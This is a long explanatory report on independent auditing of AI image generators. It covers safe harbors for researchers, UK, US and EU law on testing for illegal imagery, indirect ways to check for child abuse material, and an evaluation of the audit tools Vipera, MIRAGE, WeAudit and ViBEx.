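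The risk of a ban very likely deters some researchers from testing, because a ban can end a project and the provider doesn't have to justify it. How much testing is lost this way is unknown. A useful survey would cover which tests researchers had dropped and why, and would include researchers who never opened an account.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

A safe harbor is a provider's promise not to sue or suspend people who test its system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024 to see how close they came. Part of their comparison looks like this:

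| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For security and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | For security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | For security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
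| Midjourney | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial: allows stress tests if testers report the results | No | No | No |

The full comparison also covered public APIs, access to more than the finished output, researcher programmes and bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Midjourney had none of these. Its only positive mark was for appeals, but its 2026 terms no longer describe an appeals process, only arbitration of disputes. All the other image providers now offer an appeals process. Grok's users can appeal by email, although SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also let the company close an account without notice or a refund.

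Longpre and colleagues propose two promises, one of them legal. Under the legal promise, the company would not sue good-faith researchers under its terms or under two American laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which covers breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The company would also confirm a researcher's good faith if somebody else sued. It could not keep the sole right to decide what counts as good faith, a right that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves.

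In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or their privacy. The promise would cover only civil lawsuits, because a company can't exempt anyone from criminal law. Researchers could therefore still be prosecuted if a test picture is illegal.

The technical promise protects the account. In one version, universities or non-profits would approve researchers and give them access under the institution's own API keys. Another version, which the paper sketches in more detail, works as follows:

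1. The researcher registers the project in advance, with their affiliation, API key, timeline and any sensitive topics they plan to test.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account as usual.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is recognised, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
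4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account, but must contact the institution and give their reasons.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This procedure suits a university team. It would probably not have protected Southen, who found his first images by experimenting, published them immediately and had no university backing. Boucher came across the nudity by accident, so he could not have registered in advance, and Midjourney gave him no private channel to report it. To protect people like them, the scheme would need to allow late registration and include an option for freelancers.

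The 90-day delay also makes more sense for a security flaw than for a bias audit. Attackers can exploit a prompt that defeats a filter, but not the fact that 75% of generated lawyers are men. OpenAI promises only three months' notice before it retires an image model, so an auditor who waited 90 days to publish might leave others hardly any time to repeat the test. Findings about ordinary prompts shouldn't need a confidentiality period.

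### Would attackers pose as researchers?

A provider might worry that anyone caught making fake political photographs would claim to be studying them. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection under the legal promise depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who spread the photographs, or never reported the flaw, would have broken the conditions and could still be sued, even if they claimed to be a researcher.

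That answer is convincing, but it helps less with accounts, because a company must decide within hours whether to block someone. For these decisions, the paper relies on registration. An attacker would need a recognised institution to vouch for the project, and that institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors".

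Some impostors would get through, for instance by stealing a student's login. The damage depends on what the protection includes. If a company leaves its filters on and only promises not to close the account, an impostor gets more attempts than an ordinary user but faces the same refusals. If it switches the filters off for researchers, an impostor with one stolen key could produce thousands of harmful pictures. Most outside audits need only the weaker protection, since they test the system the public uses, filters included.

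Strict screening would exclude the independent testers who found two of the best-known flaws. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs more work on counterarguments and more evidence about the trade-offs. A trial with a few dozen registered projects could supply some of that evidence by counting how many accounts the company flagged and how many turned out to be abusive.

### What has changed since 2024

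OpenAI was the first company to act. After reading a draft of the paper in January 2024, it widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. But OpenAI's usage policy now bans unsolicited safety testing and doesn't mention the safe harbor, so a researcher who wants to test OpenAI's image filters should get written permission first.

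Permission from the provider is now the main route for testers at several companies. OpenAI considers a partner's identity, plans and safeguards, and may require a written agreement. SpaceXSI's exception for red teams also depends on its consent. Such arrangements can give researchers resources they would otherwise lack, such as the subsidised credits that OpenAI's researcher access programme offered in 2024. But the provider chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and say that applicants without connections might never hear back. An audit that needs the provider to approve its plan isn't fully independent, even if the provider doesn't interfere with the results.

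In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals, so the safe harbor's value to someone in Southen's position would depend on how far the exemptions went.

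The framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A newspaper that built an illustration tool on OpenAI's API could authorise tests of its own software, but not of OpenAI's model. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had adopted the safe harbor. None of the four image providers' policies in the first table mentions the framework.

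Davidson and colleagues instead propose that companies add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms. It would explicitly allow genuine research on sensitive topics, with ethical oversight, much as academic licences do for commercial software. For an auditor, this would be better than case-by-case permission because the conditions would be public and the same for everyone.

Researchers also tried to change the law. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA every three years, for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that their difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which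 an exemption would not change. Southen and Boucher's experience fits that reasoning, since Midjourney closed their accounts under its own terms and an exemption would not have required it to reopen them.

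## Testing for images that are illegal to create

In Britain and many other countries, it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. An auditor who tests whether a system can produce such an image may commit this crime if it does. A provider's promise not to sue doesn't protect the auditor from prosecution.

The provider's own staff face the same problem. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, so they can't find out when a safeguard fails or whether a repair worked. In English law, the Protection of Children Act 1978 provides a narrow defence for someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent or investigate crime. But a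 tester would have to prove this after being charged, and few companies would take that risk.

Even a request that a filter blocks could count as an attempted crime or lead to a report to the authorities. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) predicted that American platforms would report all AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including material that is legally protected speech. The reporting system already received more than 30 million reports a year.

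### The British testing defence

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government create a defence for authorised testers. Section 111 covers testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used that way. It also covers activities "in connection with" a test, which probably include storing and examining the pictures.

The government first planned this only for child abuse imagery. In November 2025 it widened the plan to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and text such as advice on grooming, as the minister responsible explained in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). Section 112 lists the offences. These are the ones for England and Wales, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists:

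| Material | Offences the defence can cover |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, sharing or possessing them, including drawings and other images that don't look like photographs |
| Tools and advice for child abuse | Making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for it; possessing a manual |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |
| Pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing or publishing it |
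| Intimate images of adults | Creating, requesting or sharing them without consent |
| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing it or sending it over a public network |

The list leaves out the offence of making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images of people. This offence took effect on 29 June 2026. An auditor who only tests such a tool is not making or supplying it, but one who adapts a downloaded model for an experiment might be. That auditor would need the offence's own defence, which requires having taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

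Sections 111 and 112 also came into force on 29 June, but they don't yet protect anyone. They only give the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, the power to create the defence, which still requires several steps:

1. The Secretary of State writes regulations, and consults the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on the parts that fall within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
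3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers and sets conditions. Parliament has no vote on these decisions.
4. An authorised tester who is charged with a listed offence can then use the defence.

No regulations or authorised testers appear to have been announced by early December 2026, so an auditor who produced an illegal image in Britain would have no more protection than before the Act. The offence covering generators designed for child abuse images was also not in force in late August.

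### What the regulations must settle

The Act doesn't restrict who can become a tester. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government gave as examples AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Government departments could also authorise their own staff. The government's examples did not include universities or newspapers.

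The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw it, and impose fees to recover costs. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. A minister told the House of Lords that the safeguards would be strict and mandatory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act does not specify how long testers may keep pictures, who may look at them, or whether testers must publish their results.

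These details will determine whether the tests count as independent audits. A developer could become authorised, test its own model and publish nothing. Outsiders also can't check the labels on illegal images without authorisation. To address both problems, the regulations could require testers to publish how many requests they made, how many the system refused and how many illegal images resulted. They could also authorise a second organisation to repeat some of the tests.

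One authorisation would cover the whole United Kingdom. Both governments defended this as faster and more consistent, according to a Scottish Parliament committee's report, *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The committee was content with the power in principle, but pointed out that separate, coordinated laws could also be consistent and that the Scottish Parliament would have no formal role in scrutinising the regulations.

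### Should testing be compulsory?

The argument for the defence is that a developer can fix a model before release, whereas the IWF can only remove pictures that already exist. When it announced the plan, the government said that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a webpage. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures are stronger evidence of an increase in severity than of an increase in volume.

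They also don't show how much of it came from the products that companies would test. Many such images come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Testing ChatGPT wouldn't stop an offender from running one of these models at home, but testing an open-weights model before its release could help, since the developer can't recall the files afterwards.

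The NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, welcomed the plan but wants testing to be mandatory. "To make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional," its policy manager Rani Govender said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The Act permits testing but does not require it, and a company with weak safeguards has little reason to request a test that would expose those weaknesses.

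That is a strong argument for a duty to test, but such a duty would need enough authorised testers and a rule for what counts as a pass, and neither exists yet. Who ran the test would also matter, because a company testing its own model could choose easy requests.

The Home Office worries instead that an authorised tester might seriously break the safety conditions, for example by copying illegal pictures to an unprotected computer. Regulations can create new offences for such breaches, but the only penalty they can set is a fine. That seems reasonable for poor record-keeping but far too light for someone who takes abuse images home. The regulations should therefore limit the defence to work done within the conditions, so that a tester who goes beyond them can face prosecution for the ordinary offences and possibly prison.

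### The United States

In American law, whether a sexual image of a child is illegal depends on whether the child is real and whether the image is obscene, meaning sexual material of a kind the First Amendment doesn't protect. Governments can ban people from possessing sexual images of real children, even at home. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child, partly because it also covered images that weren't obscene.

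A federal appeals court applied these rules to AI on 25 August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a minor, but they accept that the images show no real child. The court threw out the charge of possessing them at home, relying on the 2002 decision and a 1969 one that protects private possession of obscene material. The judges had concerns about the resulting state of the law, but wrote that they were "not free to redraw" the Supreme Court's lines.

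The ruling gives an auditor very little protection. The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand, and an auditor who generates an obscene image has arguably produced it. The ruling also protects possession only in a home, not in a company's office. Nor can the auditor be sure that a generated face belongs to no real person, and Pfefferkorn notes that faked pornographic images of teenage girls are not protected speech. Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the ruling has no equivalent in Britain, which lacks the constitutional rules behind it.

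Receiving an image from an online generator may also be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children argued that the law could not apply because the images showed no real child. Another appeals court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three obscene images of this kind and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This could help an auditor who gets one by accident while testing something else. But the defence doesn't cover production, and a planned test would soon exceed the limit.

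Stanford researchers have proposed a federal safe harbor for companies that test their models for abuse material, according to Tech Policy Press. Arkansas law has an exception, but it can't stop a federal prosecution. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues for better protection because current law doesn't distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing. A federal safe harbor limited to companies would not protect independent auditors.

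Two other bills in Congress deal with related problems. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish advice on removing known abuse images from training data. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes the bill as "requiring" developers to screen their data, but reports that the practices would be voluntary. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate has passed, would limit the liability of companies that store abuse material for the police. It suggests that lawmakers will accept narrow protection for people who have to handle such material, but it isn't meant for testers.

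### The European Union

The EU sets minimum rules, and each member state writes its own criminal law. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse (2011/93/EU) covers "realistic images" of children, so a generated picture can be illegal even if it shows no real child.

The directive requires member states to punish people who produce or possess such images "without right". According to its preamble, this wording allows a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. A member state could therefore probably create a defence like the British one, but the directive doesn't give auditors one directly. The directive also lets member states exempt some wholly synthetic images that a person makes and keeps only for private use, if there is no risk of them spreading. An audit intended for publication probably wouldn't qualify.

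The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2024. An auditor needs to check the proposal's progress and the law in every country where the team works or stores images.

People who release a model may also face legal questions about what others do with it. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) count researchers among the providers who may be at legal risk, and find grey areas in several legal systems. A university team that publishes a modified model with its audit should take legal advice on the release as well as on the tests.

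### Checks that don't create illegal images

Auditors without authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the training data. Organisations that handle abuse reports keep lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. An auditor can compare a dataset with such a list without looking at the pictures, and leave an authorised organisation to confirm any matches. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* notes that a Stanford report by David Thiel documented abuse material in a major training dataset.

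A confirmed match proves that the dataset contains abuse material, but a dataset with no matches may still contain new or heavily altered images that don't match the list. A model trained on a clean dataset may still be able to generate abuse material, because image models can combine things they learned from separate pictures. The check also requires access to the training data, which OpenAI and most other large providers don't release. According to Senator Cornyn, a sponsor of the PROACTIV bill, many companies don't screen their own training data for harmful material.

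Auditors can also check whether a system blocks forbidden requests. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* lists failures to block among the things a test can look for, but warns of legal and ethical limits on what testers can generate. Sending such requests to a live product is dangerous because one of them might produce an illegal image. It is safer if the provider disconnects the image model and runs only the filter on the requests, after the provider and auditor have both taken legal advice. The auditor then receives a list of the filter's decisions, and no images are generated.

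Testing the input filter alone can show that it misses certain requests, or put an upper limit on how often it does. If it blocks all of 3,000 varied requests, the true failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million attempts, and people who try to get around the filter may succeed more often. The test also doesn't cover the image model or the later check on finished pictures, either of which might still stop a request that passes the input filter.

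Auditors can also test lawful abilities separately, checking whether a model makes sexual images of adults, where that is legal and the provider allows it, and whether it makes ordinary pictures of children. A model that can't make sexual images at all is much less likely to make illegal ones. If a model can do both, the developer has a good reason to investigate, but the auditor hasn't shown that the model would combine them or that the filters would let the result through.

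An audit team can test more directly for intimate images of adults, because the British offence of creating them depends on a lack of consent. An adult volunteer can agree to a test with their own photograph. The generator usually receives no information about whether the person agreed, so a system that produces a nude image of the volunteer would probably do the same for someone who hadn't agreed. However, many providers' terms forbid this test, and the team would need strict rules for storing and deleting the pictures.

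Finally, auditors can use findings from organisations that are allowed to examine illegal material. The IWF found criminal images that users said were made with Grok Imagine. This is stronger evidence of what people can make than any of these substitutes, but it relies on the users' claims about the tool. Downloading such images can also be a crime, so auditors shouldn't collect them themselves.

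## Tools built for auditors

An audit can produce a few thousand pictures that someone has to look through. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had audited AI systems before. These auditors typically reviewed about ten pictures at a time, and the most common method was simply to look at them. Many relied on intuition and experience to decide what mattered. Without a list of things to check, they couldn't easily tell what they had missed.

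One of the five worked on a larger scale, generating about 30 pictures for each of ten occupations and using a vision-language model to identify the apparent demographics of the people shown. Another auditor who used such models estimated their accuracy at about 90%.

The five then examined 30 pictures for five minutes, first unaided and then with a diagram of the objects in them. They said the diagram worked like a checklist and helped them spot things they had overlooked. Three also found it too dense to read through.

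Vipera, MIRAGE, WeAudit and ViBEx are research tools meant to make auditing text-to-image generators easier. Several of the same researchers worked on the first three, and each tool's own developers evaluated it.

### Vipera: a map of the pictures

Vipera runs in a web browser. An audit with it goes like this:

1. The auditor types a prompt, picks a model and chooses how many pictures to make.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash examines four of the pictures, picked at random, and lists the main objects. Vipera merges the lists into a small tree called a scene graph, with branches for the foreground and the background.
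3. The auditor adds criteria to the tree, such as the gender of a doctor, and can restrict the possible answers to a fixed list.
4. Another model, GPT-5-mini, labels every picture by each criterion. Vipera shows the totals as a bar chart, and pointing at a bar highlights the pictures behind it.
5. A language model suggests more criteria by pointing out a difference between two pictures, and more prompts by replacing a word or phrase.
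6. The auditor bookmarks charts and pictures as evidence and writes notes, which a language model offers to complete.

The scene graph is only a starting point, and the auditor still has to look for anything rare. An object that appears in 10% of the pictures has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a random sample of four, and Vipera then keeps at most five items from the ends of the branches.

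Huang and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented auditor, Bob, who is looking for biases in Stable Diffusion. He enters "A cinematic photo of a doctor" and asks for 15 pictures. The scene graph lists a doctor and a nurse in the foreground, and an office and medical equipment in the background. Bob adds "gender" to the doctor, with "male" and "female" as the possible answers. The chart shows that all the doctors are men, so he bookmarks the chart and writes a note.

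When Bob runs out of ideas, he turns to the suggestions. One is to check for a stethoscope, and the new chart shows that some of the pictured doctors don't have one. Another is to replace "doctor" with "nurse". Vipera generates the new pictures, adds a branch for nurses, copies both criteria to it and shows the two prompts in different colours on the same charts. Bob can now compare the gender of doctors and nurses without setting anything up again.

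That is a quick way to find a question worth testing, but Bob hasn't answered it yet. With 15 men in 15 pictures, the true share of women could still be as high as about 20%. The fixed list also forces the labeller to choose a gender for a doctor seen from behind, so Bob should add "can't tell". The word "cinematic" may bring in the habits of film casting, which he could check by leaving it out. Before publishing, he would need to generate perhaps 100 new pictures for each job and check the labels by hand.

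### What the Vipera study measured

Huang and colleagues tested Vipera with 20 students and four expert auditors. Each person audited Stable Diffusion XL for 15 minutes with each of three versions of the tool. Everyone started with a basic version that labelled pictures and drew charts. Half then used a version with the scene graph and half a version with the suggestions, and everyone finished with the full version.

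Participants rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one. This was the only questionnaire difference between the two versions that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0397). The result is fragile because the p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. The more usual two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.08, above the customary limit of 0.05.

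The fixed order is a bigger problem. Before participants reached the full version, they had spent half an hour auditing the same model, usually on the same topic. Practice could have raised their ratings, while tiredness and having fewer new things to find could have lowered them. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had seen the full version might have judged the simpler ones by what they lacked. A third group that used the basic version three times would have shown how much practice alone changed the ratings.

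The activity logs are more informative. Participants used more criteria with either kind of help, and the suggestions also led them to try more prompts and generate more pictures. But they bookmarked less evidence per prompt, with 0.8 items in the full version compared with 1.2 in the basic one. Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a stand-in for insights, so by their measure the extra activity did not lead to more findings. The measure is crude, since someone busy exploring may forget to bookmark. Nobody tested whether the participants' findings were correct.

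In the full version, the language model wrote 78% of the criteria that participants used and 51% of the prompts. Several people said its ideas became repetitive. One expert valued the basic version because it had made him look at the pictures, and said that if he had started with the AI guidance, he would probably have just relied on it. The study doesn't report a comparison of different participants' criteria, which would have shown whether the suggestions were making their audits more alike.

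Automatic labels also misled participants. Many noticed mistakes, but only about half of those who did tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting wrong results. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who wants to use Vipera, because its charts are only as accurate as their labels.

### MIRAGE: several models side by side

MIRAGE shows pictures from several models for the same prompt, because a person who sees only one model's pictures may not realise that the pictures could have looked different. *MIRAGE* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version with four fixed models. The later version, in *Seeing Twice* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025), lets the auditor choose up to four models from a list of thirty and makes eight pictures with each. It sends the requests through Replicate, a service that hosts open models.

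While the generator makes the images, the auditor states why they chose the prompt and what they expect to see. This records their expectations before the results can change them.

Fifteen people aged 18 to 76 tried the tool for 45 minutes each. They looked at pictures from one model, SDXL-Lightning, and then from all four. One participant entered "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that all the interns were outdoors. After seeing the other models' pictures, the participant noticed that people with darker skin wore construction clothes, while those with lighter skin had office clothes, keyboards and notebooks. Others noticed that every "fancy dinner party" had a long rectangular table, as is common in the West. People who used Portuguese or Chinese found that English prompts gave more accurate pictures.

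The abstract reports that most participants shifted from examining single pictures to looking for overall patterns, although the results name only four who did. The study had no control group, so it can't show that comparing models caused the shift. Participants also saw four times as many pictures in the second step and had more time to think. Showing another group 32 pictures from a single model would separate these explanations. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work.

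MIRAGE doesn't suggest prompts, so it can't narrow an audit that way. But it encourages people to judge whole models from very few pictures. After entering three prompts, participants described one model as "cartoonish" and another as lacking diversity.

### WeAudit: from noticing a harm to reporting it

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed WeAudit for people with no auditing experience. They first watched 11 members of the public test an image generator and interviewed seven industry practitioners. The public participants could often sense that something was wrong but struggled to explain it. The practitioners wanted to know what a person had seen, why it was harmful and whom it harmed.

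WeAudit shows pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 for one prompt, or for two prompts side by side. A sidebar keeps all the user's earlier prompts and pictures. Users who need ideas can open 50 examples that the researchers took from expert audits, or see which topics other users have reported most and least.

A user who finds a problem fills in a form that includes the practitioners' questions, and describes what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The user tags the affected groups and the type of harm, and can say whether the issue concerns their own identity. The report then appears on a forum, where others can discuss it.

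Deng and colleagues tested this with 45 university students. The study lasted three weeks, but most of that time was for voluntary discussion on the forum, where 17 students posted 62 comments. The auditing took 40 minutes. The students wrote 164 reports, an average of between three and four each.

Comparison seems to have been the most useful feature. The students spent 83% of their auditing time on the two-prompt page, and 74% of the reports compared prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

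Students who opened more of the worked examples reported more problems per prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. But students who read many examples often submitted close variations on them. One read about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Copying an example that already works is an easy way to find something to report, so the correlation doesn't show that the examples helped students discover new problems.

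The list of neglected topics had the opposite effect. Twelve students said that seeing what others had covered encouraged them to try something different, and one chose disability for this reason. The reports were still narrow, with race and gender making up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these students would have covered more or fewer topics with an ordinary image generator.

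To check the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why the writer found the pictures harmful. On average, 80% said they could. Their answers measure whether a report is clear and plausible, but a clear report can describe a difference that arose by chance. One student's comment mentions six pictures from a prompt, which is far too few to rule that out. A majority of workers can also overlook a real problem. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers didn't, possibly because few of the workers belonged to the group concerned.

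Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI for a living then read the reports. All ten found them useful, and they liked the explanations of who might suffer and why. But the pictures came from a model they didn't work on, so they were imagining how they would use such reports. Some said that expressions of surprise on the forum would help them decide what to fix first, and one compared these to attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues worry that setting priorities this way puts a company's reputation ahead of the people affected.

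Paying people fairly for this work is also difficult. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so paying per report would leave most of their effort unpaid. Paying for time would reward people who only pretended to explore.

### ViBEx: quick estimates from CLIP

ViBEx lets an auditor test an idea in a second or two without making new pictures. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) start with two prompts to compare, such as "picture that shows a woman" and "picture that shows a man", and make 50 pictures from each. The auditor then adds ideas, such as "gray hair" or "smiling", to a tree of words that ViBEx turns into phrases.

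For each phrase, ViBEx uses CLIP to measure how well the text matches each of the 100 pictures. Its formula simplifies to:

lean towards men = average match for men's pictures / (average match for men's pictures + average match for women's pictures)

The tree shows the result as a colour. If the average matches were 0.64 and 0.60, for example, the lean would be 52%. This doesn't mean 52% of the people with grey hair are men. The lean could stay near 50% even if all of them were men, because CLIP gives every picture at least a partial match. Auditors should treat the colour as a hint and then look at the plots, where ViBEx arranges the pictures by how well they match.

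CLIP also makes mistakes. Its best match for "black person" was a dark silhouette, and the set contained no one with dark skin. In a test on real photographs with equal numbers of men in each group, CLIP rated the photographs labelled "white" as slightly more male than those labelled "latino".

The auditor can also ask the question in reverse by having ViBEx make five new pictures of "a person with gray hair" and show whether they look more like the men or the women. With so few pictures, a model that drew men and women equally often would still produce at least four of the same gender 38% of the time.

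ViBEx works with models on the auditor's own machine or from repositories such as Hugging Face. In an early test, nine people used the tree to describe biases they saw or suspected. Two people caused most of the errors, and about 79% of the phrases from the other seven made sense. Four experts in AI, media ethics and related fields then used the full tool on Stable Diffusion 3. Three of them compared women and men and listed 20 ideas that seemed to be associated more with one gender than the other.

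Of the four tools' evaluations, only this one tested the findings on new pictures. Eschner and colleagues generated 50 for each of the 20 ideas and counted men and women with FairFace. The new pictures confirmed all four ideas that the experts had tested in reverse, such as that "beautiful" produces women and "happy" produces men. They also confirmed that doctors are usually men and nurses women. But they did not confirm most of the leanings towards women that were based only on the original 100 pictures, because Stable Diffusion 3 tends to draw men whatever the prompt.

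It may be unfair to count some of those failures against the experts. They had looked at whether bare skin, for example, was more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men, whereas the new test checked whether a prompt for bare skin produces a woman. A model may show more skin when it draws women and still draw a man when the prompt mentions only skin. A direct test would have generated new pictures of women and men and counted how many in each group showed bare skin.

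Eschner and colleagues also ran the first step of TIBET, which lists possible biases from the prompt alone. It covered only half of the experts' ideas, missing "happy" and "bright colors", which the experts could look for in the pictures.

### Which jobs to leave to software

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied audits of a shopping chatbot, but the way they divide the work would also suit images:

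| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of tests | Software proposes, a person chooses |
| Read the system's responses and decide what to do next | A person |
| Identify failures | Software flags them, a person decides |
| Write the report | Software drafts, a person edits |
| Combine findings from many audits | Software |
| Decide which failures matter | A person |

In one study, 71 students audited a chatbot both with and without the help of auditing software. About half started with the software and the rest without it. Each student explored more widely with the software. The group as a whole tested for every type of failure on the study's list either way, so the software led more students to the same ideas but didn't add new types of failure to look for. Six students said the software's suggestions had limited their own thinking.

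In practice, the students left much of the judgement to the software, although the design had reserved it for them. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word. When the software flagged a failure, their choice of category matched the software's 96% of the time. Some of that agreement was surely justified, but the students had seen the software's answer before they gave their own.

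An image tool could avoid this by asking the auditor to label a random sample before showing the automatic labels. That would keep the auditor's judgement independent, and comparing the two sets of labels would give the error rates needed to correct the totals. In Vipera, people correct whichever mistakes they happen to notice.

### What is missing for deployed systems

All four tools' studies used open models, which don't rewrite prompts or hide their version. The table shows what each tool offers, according to its developers:

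| | Vipera | MIRAGE | WeAudit | ViBEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the studies | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and XL | Four open models | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| Automatic measurement | Labels and bar charts | None | None | CLIP scores |
| Record of the audit | Bookmarks and notes | Pictures and answers | Reports, prompts and comments | Tree of ideas tried |
| Margins of error | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
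| Log of refusals and revised prompts | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Margins of error would be the easiest to add because Vipera already counts the labels. It could calculate the margin for each bar and warn the auditor when 15 pictures are too few. It should also correct for the number of comparisons, because suggesting more criteria leads to more false alarms.

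A "test again" button would help even more. It would generate new pictures to test one finding and keep them separate from the pictures that suggested it. Generating 200 medium-quality pictures with the OpenAI model behind Images 2.0 would cost about $11.

For a commercial system, the tool should automatically log every request, including those that return no image, along with any revised prompt, the model version and the settings. It could then show the number of refusals beside each chart and, if the revised prompts are available, count how often the prompt rewriter added "man".

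Repeat runs matter because providers change their systems. Park and colleagues interviewed four industry practitioners, who wanted to see what an audit had covered and to replay a test after a fix. A tool for auditing image generators could produce 100 pictures for each of 20 prompts every month, which is 24,000 pictures a year and would cost about $1,270 at medium quality. For any single prompt, it would reliably detect only month-to-month changes of about 20 percentage points or more.

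The labelling model has to stay the same too, or a change in the labeller may look like a change in the generator. Labelling the same set of old pictures in every round could reveal changes in the labelling model.

A shared archive would let other auditors check old findings and avoid repeating work. Parts of one exist. WeAudit posts its reports on a forum, and Eschner and colleagues published the pictures from their retest. MIRAGE copies all pictures to its own storage because Replicate deletes them within an hour. But the tools have no common format. A forum of notable findings would also give a distorted view of a model, since people rarely report prompts that worked well. An archive should therefore keep every picture from a planned run, except those that are illegal to store. It would also have to state any limits on reuse, such as OpenAI's ban on training competing models with its output.

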